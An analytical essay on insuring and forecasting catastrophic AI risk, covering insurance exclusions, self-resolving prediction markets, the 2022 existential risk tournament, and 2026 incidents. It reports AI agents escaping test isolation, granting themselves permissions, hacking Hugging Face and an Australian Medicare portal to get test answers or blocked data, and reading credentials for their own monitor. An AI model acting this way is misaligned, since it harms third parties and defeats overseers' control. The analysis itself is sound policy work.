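Analysts who count only disasters that have already happened will set $\lambda$ too low. Suppose past kinds of AI accident cost $1 billion a year on average, and 40 other kinds that have not happened yet each have a 0.1% yearly chance of doing $100 billion of damage. Those 40 kinds add $4 billion a year to the expected loss, so an estimate based only on past accidents would miss four-fifths of the total.

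The example also shows that the method's result depends directly on the 0.1% probability, and the Atlanta exercise provides no practice in estimating such a number. Insurers in that exercise had to assume that the bomb had exploded and estimate only the cost. Underwriters know a good deal about the cost of contaminated buildings, but they have no special knowledge of whether an AI system will deceive its developers.

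Carpenter and colleagues want the stories to be rich in causes and details, partly so that implausible fears look implausible once spelled out. But psychologists have found that added detail can make a story seem more plausible. People often judge a specific story more likely than a vaguer one that includes it, although it can't be more likely. Keeping the underwriters independent of the writers should reduce this error, though the underwriters would still read the same vivid stories.

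### Exclusions and new insurers

Insurers have mostly responded to AI by limiting what they cover. In 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms used by much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, and it is considering more for AI agents. Bloomberg Law cites a review that found 2,369 such exclusions in filings for general liability policies across 49 states by the middle of the year. Insurers don't have to use the exclusions they file, so the number doesn't show how many customers have lost cover.

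*AI runs into its next big obstacle*, in the Hindustan Times, reports the broker Aon's estimate that more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning that the policy neither mentions AI nor excludes it. The market for explicit cover is small. Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, insures against errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million, which is 1/28,000 of the value of a firm worth $1.4 trillion. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the new AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "doesn't exist on planet Earth".

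Some policies that explicitly cover AI are narrow. According to Bloomberg Law, some cover only a listed model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. The black-box exclusion could be broad, since Anthropic itself says that developers cannot fully control any given output.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the "capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted at length in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). Governments or investors could supply the missing money, but if insurers don't know enough to judge the risk, a premium would reveal little about it even if one were offered. Anthropic already has large uninsured costs from more ordinary risks. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster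 could be too big*, reports that the company's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that it has made some promises of compensation with no upper limit.

An exclusion is hard to interpret as a signal of danger. An insurer may exclude AI because it thinks the losses will be large, because it cannot estimate them, or because its competitors have done so. Silent cover is no more informative, since a premium set without considering AI cannot reflect how dangerous AI is.

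The market for AI insurance may well grow, as the market for cyber insurance did. Cyber losses went through the same stages of silent cover and exclusions before specialist policies became common. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four measures to speed up this growth, so that insurance helps AI to be adopted faster. Even if the resulting market priced everyday failures well, its prices could still give no information about the worst ones.

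### Insurers as inspectors

Some hope that insurers will become informed private overseers. An insurer loses money if it misjudges a customer, so it has a reason to look closely, and it can raise the price or refuse cover if it finds too much risk. Boiler insurance is a good precedent. Steam boilers often exploded in the nineteenth century, and the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent its own engineers to inspect the boilers it insured.

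AI insurers have begun to do something similar. Hindustan Times describes underwriters pricing policies by simulating how often a model makes mistakes, which amounts to an audit by an outsider with money at stake. Underwriters also ask applicants for evaluation results, records of bias tests and descriptions of how humans supervise the system, according to Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026).

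Such questions can also discourage candour. According to Help Net Security, an applicant's answers may become part of the policy, and the insurer can then refuse a claim if they turn out to be untrue. The investor David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested using insurers' power to refuse claims to strengthen the industry's voluntary agreement on safety controls. If a company's staff had reported a safety problem, an insurer could in some cases refuse to cover its directors against lawsuits. Directors would then have a reason to fix reported problems, but also to prefer that problems not be recorded.

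It also helped that boilers exploded often enough for inspectors to learn from their mistakes, and that the insurer paid for much of the damage. But an insurer with a $50 million limit pays the same amount whether an accident causes $50 million in damage or kills everyone. If it puts the chance of such a claim at 1%, its expected loss is $500,000 a year. It has no financial reason to spend several million dollars finding out whether the chance is 1% or 2%, or to spend anything finding out how far the damage could exceed its limit.

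A law that required developers to carry, say, $100 billion of cover would give insurers a much stronger reason to investigate. They would study accidents with losses up to about that amount and ignore larger ones. They would also need enough capital to pay claims, since an underfunded insurer is judgment-proof too.

Inspectors might still find the causes of a catastrophe while looking for the causes of smaller losses. A crack that makes a boiler leak can also make it explode. Anthropic has disclosed that its models have evaded restrictions on their network access and given themselves permissions they did not have. That would matter both to an insurer worried about ordinary hacking claims and to anyone worried about extinction. But if a system behaved well in every test and caused no claims until it was powerful enough to stop anyone from correcting it, inspectors would miss the danger and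 the insurer would lower the developer's premium every year.

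## Forecasts on questions that can never be settled

An underwriter with no past claims still has to put a number on the danger, and so does a government that wants to charge developers for it. People in the AI industry readily offer such numbers. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent much of his career testing forecasts, does so by tying each one to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that waiting is a poor way to test a forecast that all humans will die.

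Several methods pay forecasters without waiting for the outcome. They score each person's answer against other people's answers, so the money arrives while people can still spend it. But these methods fail the last of the five conditions, because no outcome ever shows that a forecast was wrong.

### A market that settles on its last forecast

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that needs no observed outcome, so it could be used for a question such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

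1. Participants arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds what she knows herself, and reports a probability.
2. After each report, the organiser closes the market with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
3. The last report becomes the reference and stands in for the truth.
4. The last few participants get a flat fee. The organiser pays everyone else according to how much closer to the reference they moved the forecast.

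If the reference is $r$, a report of $q$ scores

$$S = r\ln q + (1-r)\ln(1-q)$$

and a participant earns the difference between her own score and that of the report before hers, multiplied by a sum of money that the organiser chooses.

If the reference is 5%, a forecast of 2% scores about −0.215 and a forecast of 5% scores about −0.199. If the chosen sum is $100,000, someone who moved the forecast from 2% to 5% earns about $1,630. Someone who moved it from 2% to 10% owes about $43, because 10% scores slightly worse than 2%.

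The last forecaster has seen every earlier report and has some information of her own, so she should be better informed than anyone before her. Earlier forecasters can't predict whether better-informed people will raise or lower their honest estimates, because if they could, they would already have adjusted them. An earlier forecaster's best guess of the last report is therefore her own probability, as long as later forecasters believe her.

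She still has one temptation. Two people who agree on 1% score −0.056, while two who agree on 5% score −0.199, so she would like to nudge the last forecaster towards certainty. That is why the organiser scores only those who have at least $k$ others after them. If the later participants have independent evidence, it gradually washes out the effect of one misleading report. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the gap between her own probability and the last report she should expect is at most

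$$\frac14\left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}-\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right)(1-\delta)^k$$

Here $\eta$ is the smallest chance that any participant sees any particular piece of evidence, whether or not extinction is coming. The quantity $1-\delta$ measures how similar the evidence would look in those two cases, with 1 meaning identical.

Suppose each participant has seen either a warning sign or a reassuring one. If warning signs appear 90% of the time when extinction is coming and 10% of the time when it isn't, 11 later participants are enough to keep the gap below one percentage point. If the figures are 60% and 40%, it takes 149. But one percentage point is a large error for a risk that may be well under 1%, and reducing the gap to a hundredth of a point with this weaker evidence takes 375. Evidence about AI extinction is probably closer to the weaker kind, so the market would need a great many participants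 who each know something different.

### When everyone shares the mistake

The proof assumes that participants are rational and indifferent to risk, and that others can infer the evidence behind a report. It also assumes that everyone's evidence is independent once the true answer is fixed, that everyone knows at least a little, and that everyone held the same beliefs before seeing any evidence. Most of these assumptions are standard in the theory of prediction markets, but they fit AI risk badly. Two engineers who have read the same test logs do not have independent evidence, and people who disagree about extinction seem to differ mainly in their starting beliefs.

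Nobody earns anything if everyone repeats the previous number, so participants have some reason to try to improve on it. This incentive does not protect them from an honest error that they all share. Suppose the forecast stands at 0.1% and an engineer has evidence that justifies 5%. She thinks later participants are equally likely to accept her evidence or to dismiss it and return to 0.1%. She should therefore expect the last report to be about 2.5% on average, and reporting that number maximizes her expected earnings, even though she believes 5%. In an ordinary market she could hold her position and collect when events proved her right, but here her earnings depend only on the others' opinion.

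Srinivasan and colleagues had not tested the market on real people, and call doing so the most important next step. They say earlier experiments with related methods were few and had mixed results. They also warn that people's estimates of very small probabilities of very large losses may be hard to elicit.

### Guessing what the others will say

The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Trout would use to set developers' fees, also works without an outcome, but its respondents answer simultaneously and the organiser then has to combine their answers. A lone engineer with alarming evidence contributes one answer among many, whereas in the self-resolving market her report could change every later forecast. But in the truth serum, no respondent's answer can mislead the others, because they don't see it. Both methods depend on respondents starting from similar beliefs, and both reward people for reporting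 their beliefs honestly, which is of little use if those beliefs are wrong.

Reciprocal scoring is simpler. Each forecaster gives her own probability and predicts what other forecasters will say, and the organiser rewards her for the accuracy of that prediction. The reasoning is that everyone who works hard on a question gets closer to the truth, so the best way to predict what other hard-working forecasters will say is to work hard on the question too. In tests on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, reciprocal scoring produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

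A diligent forecaster can find evidence of a Covid-19 policy's effects. With extinction, hard work may bring nobody closer to the truth, and then the easiest way to predict other forecasters' answers is to know their opinions already. Published results make this easier, because once a tournament has announced its median forecast, anyone who enters the next one can score well by staying close to that figure.

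Forecasts of opinion are also easy to misread. In *Introducing LEAP*, which launched a three-year survey of AI experts and other forecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its account of a question that asked panelists to predict what the panel would say. If every panelist is 80% sure that AI will transform the economy by 2040, then in 2040 nearly all or nearly none of them will probably agree that it has, rather than 80%.

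### The tournament of 2022

The institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast disasters from causes including nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Some were experts on these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record on questions that have settled, mostly about politics and economics over a few months or years. They worked in teams over four stages to refine their forecasts and explain their reasons, with prizes for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

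Extinction meant a world population below 5,000. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for extinction caused by AI:

| By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The superforecasters' figures come from 88 people and the experts' from 29. About half of all the tournament's experts dropped out before the end, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may not be typical of their fields.

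The sceptics argued that killing people in remote places would be very hard and hardly worth the effort for an AI, and that humans would defend themselves. Others replied that an AI might only need to succeed once, and that it would have a reason to strike first if it expected people to switch it off. Participants could earn money by persuading others, but after four months of debate few had changed their minds, even among the most active.

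Much of the disagreement seems to be about speed, since the gap in the table shrinks for later dates. A survey after the tournament found a similar pattern. It asked participants to assume that AI could cheaply replace human labour by 2070. The superforecasters then put extinction by 2100 at 1% and the experts at 6%. For 2200 the figures were 3% and 7%, so the experts' estimate went from six times the superforecasters' to just over twice, though the gap in percentage points only fell from five to four.

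The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people with strongly opposed views to find out where they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. They looked for near-term events that would narrow this gap, but one of the best they found would be expected to close it by only about one percentage point out of twenty. The two groups were closer on the chance that AI severely harms humanity within the next thousand years, which the worried group put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

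People who start from the same beliefs and share their evidence should end up agreeing. The superforecasters and the worried experts shared their evidence for months and still disagreed, which is a problem for a self-resolving market on extinction. If the last participant happened to be a superforecaster, the market would pay the other superforecasters and fine the experts, and it would do the opposite if she were one of the experts.

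Forecasters with the best reciprocal scores, meaning those who best predicted other people's answers, gave lower estimates. The top fifth of the superforecasters put AI extinction by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of the experts, just five people, put it at 0.24%. However, the scores may not reflect insight into AI. Superforecasters were no better than experts at predicting experts' answers, and their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar suggests that they may know one another well, because they are a small group who often discuss forecasts together.

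### Who was right about the near future?

Some of the tournament's 172 questions have since been settled, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Experts did better on AI, though both groups underestimated its progress. Experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the results that AI systems achieved on three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, while superforecasters had given 9.7%. Both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they had not underestimated technology in general.

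Individual forecasters also failed to beat the simple assumption that nothing would change. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, as one would hope from pooling information, but this helps only where people's errors differ.

The people who were best at the 38 short-term questions disagreed about the long-term danger, although the institute had hoped they would agree. Accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with what people thought about extinction.

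The institute's newer survey, LEAP, shows the same pattern on AI progress. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that a system reached 33% soon after the survey closed. In spring 2026, experts and superforecasters predicted that by the end of the year AI could complete programming tasks about three and a half hours long four times out of five. That length passed three hours before the survey ended, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. By then both groups had raised their expectations of AI's effect on society by 2040, and the superforecasters had raised theirs more.

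In the next wave, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The 2026 medians below come from a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr published in Greek.

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
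| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The experts' figure for 2100 was nearly six times the superforecasters' in 2022 but only about twice as high in 2026. The two surveys used different panels and slightly different questions, so the narrower gap doesn't show that the sceptics won the argument. The superforecasters' figure for 2030 is perhaps more telling, because it was ten times higher in 2026 than in 2022, even though only about half as much time was left. Both groups roughly doubled their estimates when told to assume rapid progress, so if they have again underestimated how fast AI will advance, they have probably underestimated the danger too.

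AI systems now make such forecasts. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook project asks them how likely AI is to cause losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. The smaller losses serve as precursor events. Harford reports that the systems put the chance of the largest loss at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

The best of these systems match top human forecasters on ordinary questions. However, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes AI as an anomaly, because both human and machine forecasters have guessed too low on it every year. Forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before, and that method may suit AI badly. Or the errors may amount to a single mistake, since AI's capabilities tend to improve together, and the next surprise could go the other way.

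### Three hundred and thirty quiet years

Could we wait and see which group's view of extinction holds up? Suppose one group puts the yearly risk at 1% and the other at 0.1%, and we begin by thinking each equally likely to be right. A year without extinction has a probability of 99% on the first view and 99.9% on the second, so it favours the second by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. The number of quiet years needed before the odds reach 20 to 1 is

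$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{\ln(0.999/0.99)} \approx 331$$

After ten quiet years, the odds would be about 1.1 to 1. The tournament's own figures are even harder to tell apart. If we start from even odds and humanity reaches 2100, the odds will favour the superforecasters over the experts by 1.03 to 1 (0.9962/0.97). This assumes that survival counts as ordinary evidence, which the selection problem puts in doubt.

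*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that we can't judge forecasts on such questions by the forecaster's record on other rare events. In its thought experiment, one forecaster knows the exact probability of every event she is asked about. A second knows it too but never says less than 1%, so he calls a one-in-a-million risk 1%. They forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Using the logarithmic score described above, we would need something like a hundred million forecasts to be confident of detecting that she is better.

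That number depends heavily on the set-up. Only one event in a hundred is rare enough for the two forecasters to differ, and because they forecast different events, luck hides most of the difference. If both forecast the same thousand events, all with true probabilities spread between zero and 1%, she would score better about nine times in ten. So one can detect a habit of exaggerating small risks, given enough small risks that can be settled. But a good record on a thousand floods and bank failures would not show whether the forecaster understood AI.

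### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore such probabilities when they decide whether to restrict AI. Insurers can estimate risk from past claims, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI to be used in this way. Scientists have counted thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or escape control. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and in the tournament the more worried experts gave probabilities at least a hundred times higher than the less worried superforecasters did. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a government that makes people give something up, such as free access to powerful models, owes them a reason, and that an unexplained number is not a reason. They republished the essay in 2026 as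 *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, adding that the newer estimates were no more rigorous.

They also suspect that the numbers are too high. People who think AI could end the world are more likely to study it. Forecasters also have a reason to err upwards, because anyone who says zero about something that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2% maximises her expected score by reporting the average, about 1%. She may feel that she is exaggerating, but the average is also the right figure for calculating an expected loss.

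The philosopher Carissa Véliz draws a similar conclusion from the spread of estimates. In a passage that The Irish Times quotes, she writes that predictions "are all over the place because we are clueless". She still ranks the estimates, adding that the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth.

It is hard to avoid doing something of the kind. Suppose a safety measure costs $C$ and would remove a fraction $f$ of the extinction risk $p$, and that extinction would be a loss of $L$. The measure is worth its cost if $p$ is above

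$$p^* = \frac{C}{fL}$$

With $L$ at $8,000 trillion, the figure used earlier for eight billion lives, a measure that costs $1 trillion and removes a tenth of the risk has a $p^*$ of 0.125%. A government that rejects the measure on cost is acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if it has never written down a probability. The median superforecaster and the median expert differ by a factor of eight on the probability of extinction by 2100, but both put it above 0.125%. The superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores put it below that.

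Narayanan and Kapoor advise choosing policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. They also say that restricting AI is likely to increase existential risk. One reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that a restriction would raise it, and that policies should work whether the risk is high or low. A commenter on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* thinks that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for much the same response. Another points out that some low forecasts may already assume that governments will intervene, in which case citing them as a reason against intervention would be circular.

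So poor estimates can be good enough for some decisions, but not for setting a fee like Trout's, which would be eight times as high if it were based on the experts' median rather than the superforecasters'. For a measure that cost $10 billion and removed a tenth of the risk, the threshold would be one in 80,000, and even the most sceptical fifth of the tournament's groups gave a figure for 2100 about seventy times higher. But that assumes somebody knows the measure would remove a tenth. If it removed only a thousandth, the threshold would be back at 0.125%, and nobody asked the forecasters how well any particular measure would work.

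## Who holds knowledge of AI hazards, and whether public bodies know more

A safety measure might remove a tenth of the risk or a thousandth, depending on how particular AI systems behave. Most forecasters have never seen the relevant test results, and the people who have mostly work for the companies that build the systems. In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the computers of several outside organisations. Enough is now known about two of these break-ins to determine who noticed first, whom they told, and whether a market or a government could have known sooner.

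### Five groups of people who know something

Much of what developers know about the hazards of their own models is local and short-lived, like the knowledge Hayek's foreman had of an idle machine. But it is more concentrated, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and they keep most of their test records secret.

| Holder | What they know | How widely it is spread |
|---|---|---|
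| Developers' staff | results of unpublished tests, records of training | a few companies, mostly secret |
| Outside evaluators | how a model behaves in tests they design | a few organisations, usually with the developer's permission |
| Victims of incidents | what happened on their own systems | many organisations, if they notice |
| Users | everyday faults in released products | millions of people |
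| Scientists | general theories of how AI learns and fails | published, but incomplete |

Users are the closest match to Hayek's tin buyers, and The Daily Economy's case against regulation relied on users' complaints. But no customer had ever used the model mainly responsible for the most serious break-in of 2026, so none could have complained about it or switched to a competitor. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the model as a highly capable research model for internal use only.

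Scientists have been the first to spot some global dangers. Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, give the examples of Clair Patterson, who drew attention to the spread of lead in the environment, and the atmospheric chemists who discovered that the ozone layer was thinning. Those scientists could measure lead and ozone, but AI researchers have much less to go on. In his Giblin Lecture, Andrew Leigh cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which only 20% thought there was at least a 50% chance that users in 2028 would know the true reasons for a typical advanced system's decisions. Hayek's suitably chosen experts might therefore have the best general knowledge of AI and still not know enough to judge its dangers.

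Hayek also mentioned an arrangement between central planning and competition, in which an organised industry, that is, a monopoly, does the planning. He remarked that many people talk about it but few like it when they see it. Knowledge of AI hazards is organised in roughly this way, since a few companies decide what to look for and whom to tell.

### Who noticed the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws. It had reduced their usual safeguards and tried to isolate them from the internet. The models reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four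 private code repositories.

OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs. About two months earlier, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and other agents going online without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents using such a board to move through the network, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI later wrote that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier.

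Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and announced it before OpenAI said its models were to blame. OpenAI (2026) says its security team had also noticed unusual activity. But Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

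So the developer had the earliest evidence, but the victim, Hugging Face, was the first to stop the attack. Its knowledge was the kind Hayek valued, because every organisation watches its own computers and has good reason to. However, a victim can notice an attack only once it has begun.

OpenAI had a small version of the planner's problem, because a company has no prices to move information between teams and has to rely on managers and procedures. A team that notices something odd in May has to make sure whoever is on call in June knows about it and understands why it matters. Much of the evidence was also in records that nobody had yet examined. OpenAI later investigated and found, as nobody outside the company could have, that training may have encouraged the behaviour, since models had sometimes earned rewards after reaching an answer by a forbidden route.

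In the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told an Australian parliamentary hearing that the Hugging Face breach, another company's accident, had prompted Anthropic to search hundreds of millions of conversation records it already held. He said the search found no similar cases on Australian websites (Infobae, *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA*, 2026).

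### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. One agency's website blocked its access to some data, so it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It copied non-public files from the portal. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Almost 100 pages of emails and texts later reached parliament, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct who knew what.

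| Period | Days | Who knew about the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | nobody, though OpenAI had the records |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | OpenAI and, from 11 September, staff at Services Australia |

OpenAI found the incident during a review of billions of past test and training runs. Four weeks later, it emailed Services Australia's public tip-off address. The agency's security staff checked that inbox once a day and did not see the message for almost 36 hours. They took until 15 September to confirm that the portal had a flaw. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after the email.

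Unlike Hugging Face, Services Australia had not noticed the attack itself. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, asked investigators to find out why. GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) had already reported government auditors' finding that the agency was not well placed to keep its services running or recover after a major breach. The audit covered the agency's response to attacks, so it did not predict this one, but it does show that officials can publicly report a weakness without fixing it in time.

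### Why no price gave a warning

Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had publicly traded shares in the summer of 2026, so no share price could directly reflect what engineers had seen in May and June. Investors in larger companies with a stake in OpenAI were only slightly exposed. A prediction market could have given a warning only if an exchange had listed a suitable contract and someone who had seen the records had been free to trade it. The Medicare portal belonged to a government agency, so no shareholders had a financial stake in its security.

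Anthropic's shares have traded since November, but American law forbids its employees, who have the best information, to trade them on important information that the public lacks. An Anthropic engineer who sees an alarming test result therefore can't legally profit from it, so the second of the five conditions fails.

The law professor Henry Manne argued in 1966 that insiders should be free to trade because prices would then become more accurate. For AI hazards, this would create bad incentives. An engineer who had sold her shares would gain from a bad accident, and one who was still selling would have a reason to keep quiet about the danger. Outsiders can sometimes work out a secret from public traces, as Alchian did with lithium, but a test run on a company's own computers may leave no public traces until something escapes.

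### Learning by trial and error

A defender of markets can reply that nobody needs to know the danger in advance. *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), a translation of a 1968 lecture, describes competition as a way of discovering facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused. Hayek said that competition is useful because nobody can predict what it will discover, and that it would be a very wasteful way of adapting to the facts if somebody already knew them all.

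The economist Ulrich Witt argues in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (Witt, 2013) that if nobody can foresee the consequences of competition in innovation, nobody can be sure that those consequences serve the common good. AI companies competing to build more capable agents may discover a new hazard the same way they discover a new product.

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the fullest case for applying trial and error to safety. He distinguished anticipation, in which a central authority tries to predict and prevent harms, from resilience, in which people cope with unexpected harms after they appear and learn from them. A government that bans a risky drug is using anticipation, whereas a drug industry that can quickly develop treatments for new diseases is a source of resilience. He thought resilience was usually better, because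 people who avoid every new risk also miss what they would have learned from taking risks.

In April 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky wrote in a letter headed *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979) that the breakdown did not refute his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". Mistakes and accidents suggested to him that risk is part of life.

Some events in 2026 support him. After the Medicare incident, OpenAI began to monitor its models in real time during tests, with an alarm if they used the internet in unexpected ways. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said this let the company tell the government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. OpenAI had taken four weeks to send an email after finding the problem with the Medicare portal.

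But Wildavsky also accepted that societies should sometimes try to prevent harm on a large scale. Ten years before the book, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, considered a world so precarious that "the slightest error could ramify throughout the system to cause catastrophe". They wrote that people in such a world would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from.

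Extinction is the extreme case. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people cannot rely on waiting to see what happens, limiting the damage and learning from experience when they could not recover from the first error. They would have to foresee new kinds of threat and pay to prevent them before anyone had proof.

A simple calculation shows how much this changes. Suppose a technology brings a benefit $B$ every year, and each year there is a chance $p$ of a first serious accident. The accident costs $L$ and teaches people how to prevent another. Over $n$ years, the expected net benefit is

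$$nB - L\left[1-(1-p)^n\right]$$

If the accident would instead kill everyone, the benefits end with it, and the expected total is

$$B\sum_{t=1}^{n}(1-p)^t$$

before subtracting anything for the deaths. With $p$ at 2% and $n$ at 100 years, people in the first case can expect a hundred years of benefits, less 87% of the cost of one accident. In the second they can expect about 42 years of benefits. Learning helps in the first case because people use the lesson afterwards.

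Bostrom's argument does not show that anticipation will work, because somebody still has to know which danger to prevent, and a precaution can also slow down technologies that protect people. Leigh points out that better asteroid detection has reduced one natural threat, and cites a model in which technological progress both creates dangers and provides the means to control them. A society that stopped all risky research might be safer from AI but more vulnerable to an engineered pandemic. Wildavsky's general preference therefore still holds for most technologies, though it can't justify an experiment whose failure would be irreversible.

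### What small incidents reveal about fatal ones

It would help if people could learn about fatal accidents from survivable ones, as nuclear regulators try to do. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme that studies incidents at reactors and estimates how likely each was to end in damage to the core. Suppose a pump fails, and only two other safety systems can prevent core damage. If one fails once in 100 times and the other once in 50, independently, the incident had a 1 in 5,000 chance of ending in core damage. The commission can make this estimate because engineers know how often the remaining systems fail.

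An AI catastrophe would also require a model to attempt something harmful, escape its test environment, and either avoid detection or act too fast for anyone to stop it. In the Hugging Face breach, the model made the attempt and escaped, and nobody stopped it in response to the first alarm. The protections that failed are ones developers would rely on against a much more dangerous model.

However, the nuclear calculation assumes that the barriers fail independently, and a broken pump does not interfere with the other safety systems. OpenAI's agents also got into the company's own network and could read 956 stored secrets, which Axios reports included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Being able to read those credentials does not by itself disable the tool, but if a model can attack the systems meant to catch it, multiplying their separate failure rates will greatly understate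 the chance of disaster.

What we can learn from a count of incidents depends on how the most dangerous systems would behave. Let $a$ be the chance of seeing a serious break-in in a given year if the technology is on course for catastrophe, and $b$ the chance if it is not. Seeing a break-in that year multiplies the odds of catastrophe by $a/b$, and seeing none multiplies them by $(1-a)/(1-b)$.

| $a$ | $b$ | Effect of a break-in on the odds | Effect of a quiet year |
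|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | × 1.5 | × 0.25 |
| 60% | 60% | none | none |
| 30% | 60% | × 0.5 | × 1.75 |

The first row assumes that dangerous systems make many visible mistakes before any catastrophe, while the last assumes that they are good at hiding, so a year with few break-ins suggests more danger. We cannot tell which row applies from break-ins alone. We would also need some understanding of why models behave as they do, which most AI researchers do not expect to have by 2028.

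People also ignore warnings they understand well. Leigh lists SARS, H1N1 influenza, MERS, Ebola and Zika as warnings, yet by early 2020 many rich countries lacked enough protective equipment and testing capacity.

### Holding governments to the same standard

A public body can avoid some of the problems that traders face. Its inspectors earn salaries, so they can study extinction risk without relying on a payout that no one would survive to collect. It can count harm to people who own no shares in AI companies. It can also pay for tests that no customer would buy, and publish the results.

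The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, evaluates advanced models. By the time OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach, the institute had measured how well GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, could sustain long and complicated cyberattacks in a test environment. OpenAI cited those results and said the breach implied that such abilities carried over to the real world. The institute had therefore published relevant knowledge about what the model could do, which is different from knowing what an unreleased model was about to do in one company's experiment.

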